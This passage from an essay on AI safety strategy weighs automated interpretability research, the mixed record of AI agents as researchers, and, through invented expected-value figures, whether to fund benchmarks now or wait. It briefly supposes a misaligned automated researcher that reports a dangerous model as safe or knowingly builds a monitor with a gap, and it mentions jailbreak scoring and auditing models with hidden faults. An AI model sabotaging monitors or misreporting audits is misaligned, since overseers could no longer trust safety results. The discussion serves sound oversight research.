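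AI systems have helped with interpretability since at least 2023, when researchers had GPT-4 explain neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes to automate far more of the process. For example, a doctor who disagrees with a model's diagnosis would say so in ordinary language. An AI agent would then turn the complaint into a hypothesis about the model's internals, find the parts responsible, compare several ways of changing them, and check the correction for bad side effects. Barez would judge the explanations by whether they help experts catch errors. This is a research plan, and no results yet show that an agent can do it.

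Anthropic's automated alignment researchers have produced results, but on easier problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) limits its claim to failures that people can already describe well. Jailbreaks are a good example, because a judge can score each conversation and the automated researcher can see at once whether a change helped. Nobody has a comparable score for whether an explanation of a network is true and complete.

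Agents have done less well where the goal was harder to score or the easy gains had already been made. In the Pando study, an AI agent barely improved the best white-box method. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, the investigators warned in their report that the agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers, and one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Working out what a network is doing requires the same kind of judgement, though newer models may have more of it.

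### Wait, or prepare?

The argument for waiting is that AI may soon let each dollar buy more research. Suppose, using invented figures, that a dollar spent on interpretability now has a 60% chance of producing its result before powerful AI arrives, and a dollar spent in two years has a 40% chance. Waiting is better if AI lets a dollar buy more than 1.5 times (0.6/0.4) as much research by then. That threshold is low for a technology that might do years of work in weeks. A funder who believes this should be reluctant to pay people now for work that an AI system could soon repeat cheaply, such as labelling features by hand or tuning an existing method.

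Waiting makes less sense for work that automated researchers will depend on, such as developing good measures of success. With a bad measure, a fast researcher would quickly optimize for the wrong thing. For example, an AI system could have improved the reconstruction scores of DeepMind's sparse autoencoders a hundred times faster without improving safety.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that automated interpretability research will be worth 100 with a reliable benchmark and 20 without one. Suppose also that this research has a 40% chance of arriving in time to matter, and that a project has a 25% chance of producing a good benchmark that nobody else would have built. The project is then worth 0.4 × 0.25 × (100 − 20) = 8. The benchmark is worth more if the automated researchers are more powerful, so expecting rapid automation is a reason to start this work now.

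Existing experiments suggest what tests to build. Karvonen and colleagues tested 1,294 claims about behaviours in Gemma that nobody planted, and an AI system can check its predictions against them without asking a person. Researchers could add models with no hidden fault, which AuditBench lacks, so that a tool scores lower when it reports a fault that isn't there. They could also train more models whose faults arise in realistic ways, because Szablewski and colleagues found that the training method strongly affects how well white-box tools perform.

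People would also have to check the results, because the AI system doing the research might be misaligned. It could then report that a dangerous model is safe, or knowingly build a monitor with a gap. Researchers can guard against some of this by having the system predict the outcome of an experiment that they then run themselves. They can test a claim about what a circuit does this way, but it is much harder to test a claim that a network contains nothing dangerous.

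Automation changes the ranking only if it helps some kinds of safety work more than others. At first it will probably help black-box testing most, since auditing agents already run such tests and can usually detect whether an attack has succeeded. Interpretability could gain more later, if AI systems finish long research programmes before powerful AI arrives. That would raise its score in the four-futures table for the future where time is short and behaviour is concealed. Under the odds that favour testing, this score would have to rise from 1 to more than 6.3 for interpretability to rank first.
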